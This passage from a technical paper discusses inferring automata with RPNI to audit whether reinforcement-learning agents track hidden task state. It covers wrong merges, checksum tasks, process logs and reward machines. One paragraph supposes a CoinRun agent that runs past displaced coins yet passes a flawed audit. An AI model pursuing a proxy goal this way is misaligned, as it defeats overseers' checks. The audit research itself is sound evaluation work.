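If 101 in the sample is replaced with 1010, which also contains two 1s, merging 10 with the start no longer causes a conflict, because it also merges 1010 with the start, and both are accepting. RPNI keeps this merge and again ends with two states, but the new automaton rejects exactly the strings that end in an odd-length run of 1s. This rule fits all five labels but is wrong. A popular variant of RPNI, which chooses the merges supported by the most comparisons, wouldn't help here because the wrong merge has more support than the right one.

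Suppose an auditor uses this table for an agent that the real system rewards for parity. For long strings under the standard setting, the backward calculation on the wrong table gives a best achievable rate of 0.92, but the true rate is 0.75. An agent that plays parity perfectly would therefore get a normalised return of 0.81, below Allchin's cut-off of 0.85.

The state labels would be wrong too. On long random strings, whether the total number of 1s is even is unrelated to whether the last run of 1s has even length. A network that held only the correct count would have a recovery of zero, and the audit would report a perception gap in a perfect agent. The capacity check would not reveal the mistake, since a fresh network can also learn the wrong labels. The auditor would also lose the structural warning sign, because a 0 takes both states of the wrong automaton to the same state, which never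 happens in a permutation automaton.

Wrong labels in the sample can make RPNI discard a correct merge. If someone had marked 11 as rejected in the original sample, RPNI would have produced three states instead of two.

Testing the odd-run automaton on new labelled strings would quickly show that it is wrong, because it disagrees with parity on about half of long random strings. Rarer errors are harder to find this way, and an agent that chooses its own symbols may trigger them far more often than random strings do. If an agent reliably beats the supposed optimum, the table must be wrong, but falling short of the optimum doesn't show whether the table is right.

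*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives conditions under which its version of RPNI must return the smallest correct automaton. The sample has to visit every state, use every transition, and contain evidence that separates any two beginnings that lead to different states. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and an auditor can't check them without already knowing the true automaton.

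### Two checksums

Allchin chose checksums because they are common in deployed code, running the code labels any string automatically, and their structure suggested that agents would find them hard. The checksums show that hard automata exist in real software, but not that such automata are common. The samples came from Allchin's own implementations of the rules.

RPNI exactly recovered the seven-state automaton for divisibility by 7 from labelled binary strings. Allchin could confirm this because the rule was known in advance, which also made inferring it unnecessary. Agents trained on the recovered automaton averaged 0.65 of the optimum, about halfway from random to perfect play, with wide variation between runs, and the probe gap was 0.30. Both figures match those for the hand-written version of the task, as expected, since the tables are identical. Agents reached the optimum when Allchin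 added training on the true state. They also reached it when their observations carried information about the state and they trained to predict the next observation, though the state was then no longer fully hidden.

The other checksum comes from the European Article Number (EAN), the number printed under a retail barcode. A checker multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds the results, and accepts the number if the total is a multiple of 10. The automaton tracks the last digit of the running total, which has ten possible values, and whether the next multiplier is 1 or 3. It therefore has 20 states, and its 10 input symbols are the digits 0 to 9. The table covers only the checksum. A rule that also required exactly 13 digits would need more than a hundred states.

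On this task, Allchin reports that agents had a normalised return of 0.18, a return gap of 0.82 from the optimum. The probe gap was 0.03, about chance, and it stayed there when Allchin used a neural probe or random strings. The network had passed the capacity check, so it could represent the state.

The first version of the preprint presented the EAN task as its clean example of high reward without the state. A short calculation, not Allchin's, shows this was a mistake. For any running total, exactly one last digit makes it a multiple of 10. An agent that knows the state therefore always wins when it controls the last step, and wins one time in ten when the digit is random. The optimum is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55, and random play wins 0.10 of the time. These figures give a control leverage of 0.50, matching Allchin's catalogue. The normalised return of random play is therefore 0.10 / 0.55 =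 0.18, the same as that of the trained agents.

The agents had learned neither to earn the reward nor to track the state. This still counts as a perception gap under Allchin's rule, but comparing the score with the random-play baseline would have shown the failure without a probe.

### Seven process logs

Allchin also inferred automata from seven public event logs, which record the steps of real cases in order. The logs cover procurement, the treatment of sepsis patients, two loan-application processes, building permits, hospital billing and road-traffic fines. None of the inferred automata was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all of them.

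The automata recovered from five of the logs have only two states, and once a case reaches a certain outcome, it stays there. An agent can play such a task perfectly without any memory by always choosing an event that leads to the permanent state if that state is accepting, or one that avoids it if not. Success on these five tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent tracks anything. In the other two automata, the outcome is decided late in the case.

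The five two-state automata could not have been permutation automata either. In each, the event that moves a case into the permanent state also keeps a finished case there, so it leads from both states to the same one. Many real processes end in a permanent outcome such as "paid" or "rejected", so their automata will usually lack the warning sign.

These automata may also be small partly because of how RPNI works. It merges any two states that the labels don't separate, so with no rejected sequences it would merge everything into a single state that accepts every string. A log consists mainly of cases that people handled normally, so it may contain few examples of what the process forbids. Seven logs are also too few to support a general claim about real workflows, and Allchin acknowledges that the conclusion rests on them alone.

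### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

More data doesn't always solve the problem, because two different rules may agree on everything that can happen in the environment. Abate and colleagues study agents that explore a small grid and infer a "task automaton" from their episodes. One task is to bring coffee to a guest, then turn on the television and go upstairs. In one of their examples, the agent can't reach a feature it needs without first crossing another, so no episode can show whether crossing the other feature is part of the task. They conclude that it is in general impossible to verify that an inferred automaton is the true one, even with full knowledge of the environment.

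An agent in CoinRun faces the same ambiguity when the coin is always beside the wall. An auditor who inferred the task from those levels might write "reach the wall" into the automaton, and an agent that ran past displaced coins would then pass the audit. Abate and colleagues reduce the problem by testing whether each feature can be ignored without misclassifying any recorded episode. This favours simpler rules, which can still be wrong.

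When an agent observes only part of its environment, the smallest automaton that explains the rewards may leave out information the agent needs. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms along a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine that gives a reward whenever the agent eats a cookie predicts every reward correctly without remembering anything. But to play well, the agent has to remember whether there is a cookie and what it has learned about where the cookie is. A four-state machine tracks this, with states for no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

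Both machines describe the same rewards. An auditor using the smaller one would have nothing to probe for, but with the larger one could test whether the agent remembers where the cookie is. The smallest automaton here leaves out information a player needs, because it describes when rewards arrive and not how the hidden parts of the environment change. In the string tasks, by contrast, the smallest automaton sometimes contains more than a player needs.

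Wu and colleagues infer two machines, one that predicts rewards and one that predicts what the agent will observe next. In their example, an agent needs a key to enter a locked room. The smallest machine that predicts the rewards doesn't record whether the agent has the key, but the machine that predicts observations does, because the door opens only for an agent with the key.

Their experiments also show how much the size of an inferred automaton can depend on the amount of data. In a 25 × 25 grid, the full method found a reward machine with two states from either 1,000 or 10,000 episodes. When they inferred the reward machine without help from the other machine, it had 15 states with 10,000 episodes and 218 with 1,000. Some of the extra states may have been necessary, since the reward machine also had to account for hidden changes in the environment. But the environment was the same in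 both cases, so the increase from 15 to 218 came from too little data.

### Tasks with no small automaton

Some rules have no finite automaton. To check that a string contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, a recogniser has to track the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit. Matching brackets nested to any depth poses the same problem. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) uses RPNI as a component in learning automata with a counter and a finite set of states.

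An exact audit may still be possible for such rules if the strings are short enough. With 32 symbols, the difference between the counts has at most 65 values, so the oracle is still easy to compute. A rule that the second half of a 32-symbol binary string must copy the first is harder to audit, because the automaton needs a different state for each of the 65,536 possible first halves. A computer could still calculate the optimum, but no experimenter could collect enough examples of every state to train an ordinary state probe.

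The number of states grows just as quickly in tasks that involve many separate facts. A workflow with ten independent fields, each with ten possible values, has ten billion states. An auditor could probe each field separately, but would need another way to estimate the best achievable return.

In other tasks, the same sequence of events sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, so no deterministic automaton can fit the data. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the approach to rewards that depend on both history and chance. When people judge the quality of work, such as a written summary, there may be no agreed rule to infer, and a table fitted to their past decisions would describe only those decisions.
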